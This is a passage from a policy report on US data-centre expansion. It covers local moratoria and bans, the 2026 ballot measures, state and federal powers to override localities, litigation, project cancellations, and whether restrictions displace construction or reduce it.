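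High prices should eventually attract new power plants and ease the shortage. How long that takes depends on turbine deliveries, grid connections and how many data centres companies build.

### What bills after 2025 could show

The studies of past prices end by 2024, before PJM's first very high auction price reached bills in June 2025. Researchers could now compare PJM utilities that own most of their power plants with those that buy capacity in the auction. If the market price is the main cause, household bills should have risen much more at the utilities that buy capacity, even where data centres grew at the same rate. The comparison would have to allow for fuel prices and storm damage.

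PJM could help resolve its dispute with SemiAnalysis. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) already includes a simulation of the auction without the price cap and floor. PJM could run the same simulation once without new data centres, once with SemiAnalysis's supply estimates, and once with both changes. This would show how much the two cost estimates overlap.

State commissions would have to supply the remaining evidence. They could publish the total that data centres pay and the total that utilities spend to serve them, without revealing any one company's contract. They could also compare each utility's forecast for 2028–29 with the power its data centres use that year. If demand falls far short of the forecast, customers will have paid for unneeded capacity. If demand matches the forecast and prices stay high, the region will have needed more supply, regardless of any faults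 in the auction.

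## Restrictions adopted so far and who can override them

Counties and cities can refuse data centres, and around 500 American localities have done so, most of them temporarily. States have been slower to act, and Congress has passed no restrictions. Local governments get their power over land use from the state, so a state legislature could override almost any of these refusals, though few have tried.

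### Local pauses, rezonings and bans

Most local restrictions are moratoria. They usually last 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, a dataset covering 2018 to April 2026. A few places in Washington State used them against cryptocurrency mines in 2018. Moratoria were rare until 2025, when companies began proposing large campuses in communities that had no zoning rules for such projects.

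In one week of September 2026, officials in nine places approved new moratoria, according to Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026), from the regulation tracker Strisker. They ranged from 120 days in Woodburn, Oregon, to 18 months in Lima, Ohio, which exempted a Google site already under construction. At least three of the nine had no pending application. In McDonald, Ohio, by contrast, the village council voted the day after a developer presented plans for eight to 12 buildings on a former steel mill site.

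On 9 November the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its data-centre moratorium to 30 June 2027, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Until then, the city will not accept applications to rezone land for data centres or to build or expand them.

Changes to the zoning code have no end date. Loudoun and Fairfax are among the Virginia counties that have moved data centres from by-right development to special permits, according to Tech Policy Press' *the state of data center policy in the united states*. In September 2026 Prince William County's planning commission recommended ending by-right approval there too. The commission advises the elected county board, which makes the decision. Data centres would still be allowed, but the vacant land that developers hold in the county could lose taxable value if approval becomes uncertain.

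Permanent bans are less common. In September 2026 Woodford County became the first county in Kentucky to adopt one, when its governing body voted unanimously to prohibit data-centre construction and restrict landfills and large battery storage. The ban has no expiry date, but a later county government could repeal it. Voters in Monterey Park, California, adopted a ban in June 2026 by 86% to 14%. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* notes that at least one project there was almost ready to build.

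Some places require a public vote on large developments or on subsidies for them. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI plans a campus, voters decided by 66% to 34% that the city needs their approval to create large tax incremental districts. These districts use the growth in property tax from a project to pay for public works that serve it. A company could still build there without this subsidy.

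Where state law prevents a local ban, a locality can still set standards that many projects would fail. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends this approach to campaigners and suggests that local governments add grounds for rejecting projects throughout the approval process.

### How many places have restricted data centres

Published counts differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things.

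| Compiler | Date (2026) | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | 54 | Local moratoria |
| Linklaters | July | Over 100 | Local moratoria |
| Heatmap | August | Over 530 | Local laws that ban or restrict data centres |
| FracTracker Alliance | August | Nearly 590 | Bans, moratoria, zoning updates and other restrictions in force |
| Scripps News Group | October | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban |

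The law firm Duane Morris cites the lowest figure, and Linklaters, another law firm, gives the next lowest. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites Heatmap's figure. The Scripps figure, from KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), is the best current estimate of how many places have refused data centres, because it is the most recent and counts places rather than laws.

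FracTracker's count is easier to check because the group, which maps energy and industrial projects, keeps a public spreadsheet of local measures, including proposals. In *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, Tilton (2026) found nearly 700 entries in August, 84% of which local governments had enacted. A locality that adopts a pause and then changes its zoning could appear twice, which may be one reason the total exceeds Scripps's.

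The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 is little more than 1% of them. Most of the rest have no site a developer would want, so companies could have lost a much larger share of the usable sites. Tilton found that only a quarter of the measures were in rural areas, where companies plan two-thirds of new data centres. She suggests that cities may have acted first because they have hosted data centres for longer.

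The totals also include restrictions that have not stopped any projects so far. Officials in Wiscasset, Maine, proposed a 180-day moratorium after a $5 billion plan for town-owned land had collapsed. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) lists Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Gardner, Kansas, among the places where a moratorium failed to pass.

### The ballot measures of 2026

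On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, sorts them by type:

| Measure | Result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial ban | Approved | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
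| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning for areas that had none | Approved | 2 | Ohio |
| Public vote on certain projects | Approved | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 |
| Financial guarantee from subsidised developers | Approved | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Non-binding statement of support | Rejected | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
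| Land-use change to allow data centres | Rejected | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Rejected | 1 | Ohio |
| Extra review of large projects | Rejected | 1 | North Dakota |

The 40-to-1 score overstates the number of separate decisions. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding, and four concerned parcels for the same $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio. Just over half of the 41 were in Ohio, where *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) describes overwhelming support for restricting huge data centres. Some of the partial bans allow only narrow exceptions, while others prohibit only large sites.

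The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a small town where Applied Digital is building a multibillion-dollar data centre. Residents proposed requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development. Voters rejected this by 325 to 105. The rule would not have affected Applied Digital's project, which the council had cleared the way for in 2025. Greenwood (2026) writes in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor argued the reviews would be too expensive for a small city and could burden other businesses. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the measure's supporters blame its defeat on a campaign against it. Under either explanation, the result is little evidence of whether Harwood would welcome a second data centre.

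Clarksville, Arkansas, gave the industry a clearer win on 1 December. Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, reports that voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that Serverfarm is already building. The city leases the project to companies linked to Serverfarm, which make a negotiated payment instead of paying property tax. Rent from the company, not local taxes, normally repays such bonds. The bond limit is more than eight times the project's announced price, probably to leave room for tenants' servers and their replacements.

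Opponents had forced the Clarksville vote by collecting 425 signatures against each of two ordinances. But McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote was about how to finance the data centre, not whether to build it. By 5 December, the restrictive side had won 46 of 49 measures, a count that includes Clarksville's two and six from earlier in the year. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a ban on data centres that use 25 MW or more, individually or combined.

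These places are not a random sample. Most votes take place because residents gathered signatures or officials expected a fight, so towns whose residents are content with their data centre rarely hold one. Restriction could also win in every town even if the public were fairly divided, for example if 60% of voters in each town opposed data centres. The margins are more informative than the number of towns, and they range from two to one in Port Washington to six to one in Monterey Park.

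### Maine, New York and the states that declined

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. Its bill would have stopped new approvals for data centres above 20 MW until November 2027 while a council studied the industry. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill, so a bill with that exception might well have become law. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* reports that she expected the mill project to create more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones.

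New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits in early June, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she instead issued Executive Order 62, which pauses environmental permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation for data centres that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW. Because the order includes sites that "can consume" that much, a company can't avoid the pause by running a large site at low power at first.

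The order leaves a good deal untouched, as the law firm Foley explains. It does not apply to:

- sites that cannot use 50 MW;
- data centres mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research;
- applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July;
- zoning, building permits and other local approvals.

A large project can therefore go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the department. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no end date. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

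The legislature's bill is stricter. It would apply to sites of 20 MW or more, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres, and require a public hearing before future permits. A member of Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks continued. The bill was still awaiting her action in September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*), and on 2 December lawmakers and campaigners were still urging her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). A developer planning a 40 MW site can apply for permits now but would face a freeze if she signed the bill.

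State and local governments can also disagree. In September the town board of Massena, New York, voted down a moratorium that would have blocked a 400 MW project. The state's order could still delay that project if it needs one of the paused permits.

Other states have considered moratoria without adopting them. The table draws on McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) and a review by the policy-tracking company MultiState.

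| State | Proposed pause | Outcome by 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Final local approvals, until July 2028 or until the backlog of grid connections clears | Defeated |
| New Hampshire | One year | Voted down |
| Oklahoma | Three years, for sites of 100 MW or more | Missed legislative deadlines |
| South Dakota | One year, in two bills | Neither advanced |
| South Carolina | All state and local approvals until 2028 | In committee |
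| Vermont | AI data centres above 100 MW, until July 2030 | In committee |

MultiState suggests that state legislators weigh local complaints against tax revenue and economic development, while city councils hear directly and persistently from the people who live near a site. Party seems to matter little, since these bills failed whether Democrats or Republicans sponsored them.

### From incentives to regulation

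Legislators have nevertheless changed what they propose. Tim Bernard, who tracks bills for an environmental-justice group, reviewed 308 bills from the years up to summer 2025 and found that about 32% would have created or increased incentives for data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) puts the share at about 11% of 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures. Almost 90% of these newer bills tried to address or investigate problems that data centres cause. Some of the incentives still proposed also aim to reduce harm, for example by helping companies capture waste heat.

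The number of bills on incentives fell from about 98 to 54 while the total number of bills rose by half. This change is too large to be an accident of how the bills were sorted, but the comparison does not show exactly when it occurred because the earlier group of bills covers several years.

By the end of July 2026, legislatures had adopted 47 of the 473 bills, or 10%. Of these, 16 imposed new rules, nine reduced incentives and 12 ordered studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025. New subjects include limits on the non-disclosure agreements that developers ask officials to sign, and deposits to pay for clearing a site if its owner abandons it.

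### How a state can override its localities

States can override a local refusal most directly by taking over the decision, as West Virginia has done for data centres it certifies as "high impact". States can also define what localities may consider, or set a deadline after which a project counts as approved.

Texas counties have little zoning power. When Hood County considered a moratorium, a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action, according to News From The States. The proposal failed. Opponents can therefore defeat a county moratorium in Texas without a new state law. Cities are in a stronger position because they have zoning powers.

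After moratorium bills failed in South Dakota, the legislature passed a law that bars the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centres. A later legislature could repeal the law, but would have to do so openly.

Christian Britschgi, who covers land use for the libertarian magazine Reason, doubts that many states will override local refusals. Housing advocates have had some success in getting states to override towns. State laws now allow backyard homes and apartments on former commercial land in towns that had long resisted them, because state legislators tend to favour growth more than town councils do. But Britschgi argues that legislators and governors have joined the opposition to data centres, and that some of those governors once courted the industry.

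Public finances support his argument. A new apartment block mainly affects its neighbours, while lower rents help people across the region, so a state has reason to overrule the neighbours. A data centre pays most of its local tax to one county, while the state often gives up the sales tax and households across the utility's territory may pay more for power, so state legislators can have less reason than the host county to want one. West Virginia, which does override local zoning, also takes a share of the resulting property tax.

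Britschgi's prediction is about politics in 2026, and it could prove wrong if public opinion changes or if a state's budget comes to depend on the industry. It also applies less well to states that already limit local power.

### What Washington can do

The federal government has the most control over its own land, where counties generally cannot enforce zoning. In July 2025 the energy department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres. Companies that build there still need electricity, and state environmental rules may apply. Federal land is scarce in much of the East, where many companies want to build.

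Faster federal permits help less, because most projects on private land need few of them and they do not replace a county's rezoning. A 2025 executive order told agencies to speed up their reviews of data centres. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centres that supply their own electricity. That could shorten the wait for power, but it would not overturn a local refusal.

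The federal government would need pre-emption to override zoning on private land, meaning a federal law that displaces conflicting state and local rules. The president cannot do this by order unless Congress has already granted the power. Britschgi cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. Under that law, localities still decide where mobile-phone masts may go, but they cannot effectively prohibit service or take unreasonably long to decide on applications. They must also give written reasons for any refusal, supported by substantial evidence. A similar law for data centres would let counties keep their hearings and zoning maps but make a total ban hard to defend in court.

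A similar law on power lines disappointed its supporters. In 2005 Congress let federal regulators approve certain transmission lines if a state withheld approval for more than a year. The regulators took this to include lines a state had rejected outright. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which now campaigns against Virginia's data-centre tax breaks, challenged that reading, and in 2009 a federal appeals court agreed with the group. Congress did not rewrite the provision until 2021.

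Congress has so far done little either to restrict data-centre construction or to override local restrictions. Bernard counted 43 data-centre bills in Congress, 14 of which proposed new regulation. None of the 43 had become law by the end of July. The moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has not advanced. A law to override local bans would be difficult to pass because members would have to vote against restrictions that their own constituents had just approved.

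### Refusals in court

A company that loses a local decision can sue without waiting for a new law. Its best argument is often that the local government had no power to act. GatherGov's *data center site selection 2026* reports that Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a lawsuit, and that other Texas counties then dropped similar plans. One lawsuit can deter other local governments, especially small counties that cannot afford a long defence.

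Elsewhere, companies argue that officials changed the rules too late, as the developer ECO TIP West does in its suit against Chatham County, North Carolina. Courts in many states protect an owner who has relied on a valid approval, though they disagree about how much the owner must have spent or built. Places such as Lima reduce the risk of such claims by exempting projects under construction.

Developers have a harder time arguing that a temporary pause takes their property without payment. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that moratoria lasting 32 months around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. Courts instead consider the length of the pause, the owner's expectations and the economic loss. A six-month pause to write zoning rules should usually pass this test. A permanent ban is more open to challenge if it leaves land with no other valuable use, but farms and ordinary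 industrial sites normally have other uses.

Residents also sue, sometimes to obtain a vote. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of tax incentives for a data centre sued after the city refused their petition for a referendum. In March 2026 a judge ruled that the city's charter did not allow a vote on the incentives ordinance, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. The original organisers then tried to withdraw the petitions, which the clerk also refused to allow. A residents' group sued to have the signatures accepted, and a company sued to have them withdrawn.

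## Whether restrictions reduce building or move it

When a county refuses a data centre, the company may build the same capacity elsewhere. So far, refusals seem to have affected where and when American data centres open more than how many open. But most of the evidence concerns capacity due by the end of 2026, which companies planned before local opposition became widespread. A larger effect could appear from about 2028.

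### What decides where a data centre goes

Companies look first for a site that can get enough power soon. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, calls power the main constraint and ranks fibre connections nearly as high. Land, water, natural hazards, taxes and permission to build also matter. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a grid connection now takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Tax breaks usually affect only the choice between sites that already have power.

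How far a project can move depends on what its servers do. A signal travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a server 1,000 km away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice that. But a cloud company that keeps live copies of a bank's records in several buildings usually has to keep those buildings within about 100 km of each other, because such delays matter a great deal to it.

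Data centres that train AI models do not need to be near users, so a company can move a training project to another state if it finds a large enough site there. The chips exchange data constantly, so companies prefer to put them on one campus, which may need hundreds of megawatts. A cloud data centre that is refused a permit, by contrast, is more likely to be built in the next county.

Ma tested whether new power plants follow data centres, using records from 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024. The method, double machine learning, predicts both data-centre floor area and new generating capacity from each county's income, output and other characteristics. It then checks whether counties with more floor area than predicted also added more generating capacity than predicted. In the main estimate, a 2.7-fold increase in floor area was associated with 3.0 MW more new capacity in that year. The figure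 fell to 2.0 MW when Ma limited the influence of extreme values such as Loudoun County's.

| Region | Change in new generating capacity for a 2.7-fold increase in floor area |
|---|---|
| West | +4.8 MW |
| South | +0.3 MW, indistinguishable from zero |
| Midwest | −0.2 MW, indistinguishable from zero |
| Northeast | −0.8 MW |

Ma suggests that power plants take about three years to follow data centres, but the third-year estimate of 1,620 MW has a margin of error that includes zero. It is also hard to believe, because the average county added only 9 MW a year. The regional results are more useful. They suggest that companies cannot count on local power supply to grow wherever they are allowed to build, though a data centre can also draw power from plants in other counties. The study did not measure restrictions, and the "displacement" it mentions in the Northeast refers to power generation,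 not to data-centre projects that moved.

### What happens after a refusal

When a company loses a vote or withdraws its application, it may cancel the project, delay it, or move it nearby or to another state or country. Local officials cannot tell these outcomes apart at first.

The largest project known to have ended is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, where the developers QTS and Compass planned 22 million square feet of data centres on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. The county approved the rezonings in December 2023, but the Virginia Court of Appeals later voided them in a dispute over public notice. QTS dropped the project and its appeal in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). No replacement of that size has appeared nearby, although companies were still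 building other data centres in Prince William at the end of 2025. QTS and Compass can still serve the same customers from their campuses in other states, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost capacity they have replaced there.

When a site is put to another use, we can at least tell that a data centre will not return to it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon is giving up four planned buildings in Northern Virginia and that the land will go to homes and mixed uses. WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026) describes a similar switch to housing. Both communities will have more residents to serve, and probably much less taxable equipment, than they would have had with data centres.

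The developer Tract moved its plans a short distance. It withdrew a $14 billion proposal west of Phoenix in April 2024 after planners in two neighbouring cities, Buckeye and Goodyear, objected. In August 2024 it announced a larger campus within Buckeye. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) counts the first proposal as a cancellation and excludes the later one from the tally. That is a fair way to record the power of local opposition, but it would be wrong to subtract the $14 billion from national investment.

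Microsoft is a less certain example. It withdrew a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025, and a few months later won approval for 15 more buildings in Mount Pleasant, in the same county. It already owned land in Mount Pleasant and might have expanded there anyway.

Companies can also withdraw a proposal before a vote so that they can refile sooner. Google did this in Indianapolis in September 2025, minutes before the council was due to vote on its project. Gutierrez explains that the withdrawal let Google file again after three months, whereas a denial would have meant waiting a year. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, supervisors refused to let the developer Balico withdraw its project and then voted it down.

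Delays can harm a project as much as a formal refusal. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, was due to start operating in late 2026. State regulators questioned whether its gas turbines would stay below a pollution threshold, and the proposal drew about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but these still need a gas pipeline, which the state refused to let cross its land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Opposition slowed each step, but the missing pipeline caused most of the delay.

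Moves to another state are the hardest to trace, because companies seldom name the sites they turned down. A company that loses a vote in Indiana and announces a campus in Texas a year later may have planned both from the start.

A local refusal does not always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reports that after a local vote against a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the vote.

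### Counting cancelled projects

Data-centre cancellations have risen quickly. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites Heatmap's totals of two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) found at least 20 more in the first quarter of 2026, based on press reports, public records and company announcements.

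In the most recent count, community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The count comes from Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), the climate consultancy that also published Gutierrez's study. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) divides the 16 into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals. Formal denials were rarer in Gutierrez's earlier sample, where developers usually withdrew before a vote, so local governments may have become more willing to refuse projects outright.

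Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* gives a much larger number because it combines blocked projects with delayed ones.

| Compiler | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | First quarter of 2026 | At least 20 | $41.7 billion | Cancelled after local pushback |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
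| Gutierrez | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped by community opposition |

Relae's count of 16 cancellations and Heatmap's earlier count of 20 use different criteria, so the lower figure is not evidence that cancellations have slowed. Gutierrez includes a project only if it is for AI, is at least 100 MW where the size is known, and failed mainly or partly because opposition was a main cause. A project that failed for lack of a grid connection does not count, even if residents also opposed it. Of the 46 projects, 14 had only stalled and three had returned in a modified form. The published categories add up to 47, so at least one project is counted twice.

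The dollar totals are even easier to misread. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* also gives $64 billion, for projects blocked or delayed by local restrictions, but that figure comes from an older Data Center Watch report and is unrelated to Relae's.

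Announced values also differ in what they include. Heatmap's 20 projects total at least 3.5 GW, and their announced value works out to about $12 billion per GW. That matches the cost of a facility without servers in Epoch AI's model, where a complete site costs $38 billion per GW. Relae's $64 billion could therefore correspond to as little as 1.7 GW if it includes servers, or more than 5 GW if it does not.

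### Why announcements overstate losses

A developer that needs one site may apply for several. Suppose a company wants to build one 500 MW campus and files plans in four counties, where three refuse and the fourth accepts. A project tracker could record three cancellations totalling 1,500 MW, even though the company builds everything it intended to.

The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that some large projects listed in an early Data Center Watch report had not faced local opposition. Their developers had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. Other projects were late because of ordinary permitting or changes in regulation.

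Many announced projects also had little chance of opening. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a planned 5 GW campus in Texas called Data City, whose first 300 MW were due in 2026. Satellite images showed no work on the site. By April 2026 large customers had asked to connect more than 410 GW to the main Texas grid, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that "phantom" demand from data centres that nobody is likely to build.

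A project becomes more credible once it has secured at least two of land, power and permits. If a county refuses a project that has none of them, the expected national loss is the project's announced size multiplied by its small chance of completion. For a 1 GW proposal with a 10% chance, that is 100 MW. Estimates of the loss would be better if trackers recorded how far each project had got.

The cancellations can look large or trivial depending on the comparison. Relae's $64 billion is more than the $49.3 billion that companies invested in American data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks industrial projects. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because companies would have spent the $64 billion over several years. The $64 billion is also less than 3% of the $2.48 trillion of projects due to start construction between 2026 and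 2028, but this share understates the loss, because many of those projects will never start.

### Limits in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Three places abroad limited data centres well before the American backlash, so their later history gives some idea of what to expect.

| Place | Limit | What companies built afterwards | What replaced the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pause on new data centres from 2019 to January 2022 | Mainly projects with earlier approval; large growth in Johor, Malaysia | Small quotas that companies compete for |
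| Amsterdam area | One-year halt from July 2019 | Projects with existing permits, then new ones in chosen zones | Zones and power limits; national limits on hyperscale sites from 2022 |
| Dublin | Almost no new grid connections, expected to last until 2028 | Sites that already had connection contracts | National rules since December 2025 that require new sites to supply power |

Singapore is the clearest case of displacement. Its data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and the government had little land or clean power to spare. After lifting its pause on new data centres, the government awarded only about 80 MW of new capacity to four bidders in 2023, in a market of roughly 1,400 MW. In a 2024 plan, it promised at least 300 MW more, on condition that new sites were efficient.

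Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, close enough for servers in the two places to work together. It had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021, and by 2024 it had more than 1,300 MW in operation, under construction or committed. Most of that growth came after Singapore's pause had formally ended, so the tight quotas probably mattered as much as the pause.

Singapore's limits do not explain all of Johor's growth. Land and electricity were cheaper in Johor, and the AI boom brought Chinese and American companies that might have chosen it even without those limits. By late 2024 Johor had itself rejected nearly 30% of applications, partly to protect its water and power. Shortages of these resources can therefore limit how many displaced projects a neighbour absorbs.

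The Dutch limits provide weaker evidence. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres in July 2019, saying that the centres took up too much land and grid capacity. A year later, the two municipalities resumed approvals in designated zones, with a ceiling on total power. Developers that already had land and permits kept building, so the halt did not suddenly reduce the region's capacity.

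In February 2022 the Dutch government paused approvals for hyperscale sites, defined as those covering more than 10 hectares and using at least 70 MW. Permanent rules now confine them to parts of two northern municipalities where Google and Microsoft already had campuses. In March 2022 Meta announced a campus in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, and later that year it gave up a 166-hectare project in Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. Meta was evidently planning both at once, so the two outcomes alone do not show that the Dutch project moved to Spain.

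Limits on data centres can take effect slowly, as they did in Dublin. From about 2021 the Irish grid operator stopped offering new connections to data centres in the area, where they were straining the network. Data centres' electricity use across Ireland still rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to about 7 TWh in 2024, because companies were filling buildings with connection contracts signed years earlier. Irish newspapers reported in 2022 that Amazon and Microsoft had paused Dublin projects and were looking at London, Frankfurt and Madrid instead. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator adopted rules that require a large new data centre to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its demand. It must also eventually cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

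All three limits reduced approvals in the places that adopted them, but none had stopped growth there within two or three years. An American county has even less control over total construction than Singapore or Ireland, because a company can build in a neighbouring county and keep the same currency, the same national regulator and often the same utility.

### National capacity since the backlash

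American construction was still growing in 2026. The property firm CBRE found a record 7,481 MW under construction in the main North American markets in the first half of the year, 25% more than a year earlier. Customers had already leased 80% of it, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, and only 1.4% of existing space was vacant. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledged the cancellations but reported that construction starts were still rising sharply.

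Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecasts for the end of 2026 also barely changed over six months. Their estimate of the capacity that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America moved by about 1%, and their colocation estimate by less than 5%. They conclude that opposition mostly stops speculative proposals and only delays well-funded ones. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but it checks them against satellite images, which are better evidence than press releases.

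However, the forecast cannot show the later effects of refusals in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves say that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening. A site that a county refused this autumn would seldom have opened before 2028, so its loss could not appear in a forecast for 2026. Dublin's contracts similarly hid the effect of its grid limit.

Some of the changes attributed to the backlash have other causes. Companies were already moving to rural areas for land and power. The largest Gulf project, a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi involving OpenAI, dates from May 2025, before the surge in American cancellations. Cheap energy, government money and access to American chips are enough to explain it. It would count as displacement only if its backers would otherwise have built the same capacity in the United States.

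Generating power on site helps companies avoid the queue for a grid connection, but they still need local approval. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that projects relying wholly or partly on their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity. These projects can also provoke more opposition. Balico's plan in Pittsylvania County included a 3,500 MW gas plant, and a Harvard study of the plant's health costs helped defeat the plan.

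Investors' reaction to the November 2026 elections also cannot show whether restrictions reduce building or move it. Voters backed nearly every local restriction on the ballot, but the share prices of cloud and chip companies also depend on interest rates and on how much profit people expect from AI. Lenders' decisions about individual sites would be more informative. Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after local resistance, delays and investor concerns, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). The county had been discussing a two-year moratorium, which may have been enough to make investors nervous.

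### Refusals compared with shortages

Shortages of power and equipment have probably delayed more capacity than permit refusals. E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow* reports a forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 would slip to 2027 or later. If the late projects were of average size, they would total 5 to 8 GW. The firm blamed power constraints, community opposition and scarce grid equipment.

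Knuhtsen and colleagues call this forecast far too pessimistic. They found more capacity under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone than the roughly 5 GW Sightline counted in the United States. The dispute is partly about which projects to include. Sightline follows announcements, so its sample contains many projects that were never likely to open on time. Patrizio describes a later report by another firm, Currence, but its headline figures match Sightline's (16 GW due and 5 GW under construction), so the report does not look like independent support.

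Outsiders could easily mistake a power-supply problem for a refusal to permit a data centre. Eagle Rock Partners abandoned a $6 billion, 1,000 MW project in Christian County, Illinois, in August 2026. The county board's president told the Illinois Times that the company was worried about its planned power supplier, an unbuilt gas plant (Olsen 2026, *Data center developer abandons plans for Christian County*). In Tonawanda, New York, hundreds of residents attended a meeting about a proposed 300 MW data centre, but the Rockefeller Institute found that the application was on hold because of a backlog at the grid operator.

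Refusals reduce the new capacity built nationally only when approved sites are scarcer than everything else a data centre needs. Suppose manufacturers can supply equipment for 10 GW of data centres in a year, and companies have approved, powered sites for 14 GW. If counties refuse 3 GW of those sites, 11 GW remain and companies still build 10 GW. If counties refuse 5 GW, only 9 GW remain, and companies build 1 GW less.

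In 2026, restrictions seem to move construction around the country more than they reduce it. Some major makers of grid equipment have sold their main products three to four years ahead, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that if one buyer drops out, the next in line takes its place. The turbines and transformers meant for a refused project would therefore go to another one. But refusals do more harm to national capacity if they block the few sites that could get power quickly, because a county with a high-voltage line and a spare substation is much harder to replace than one with only a large field.

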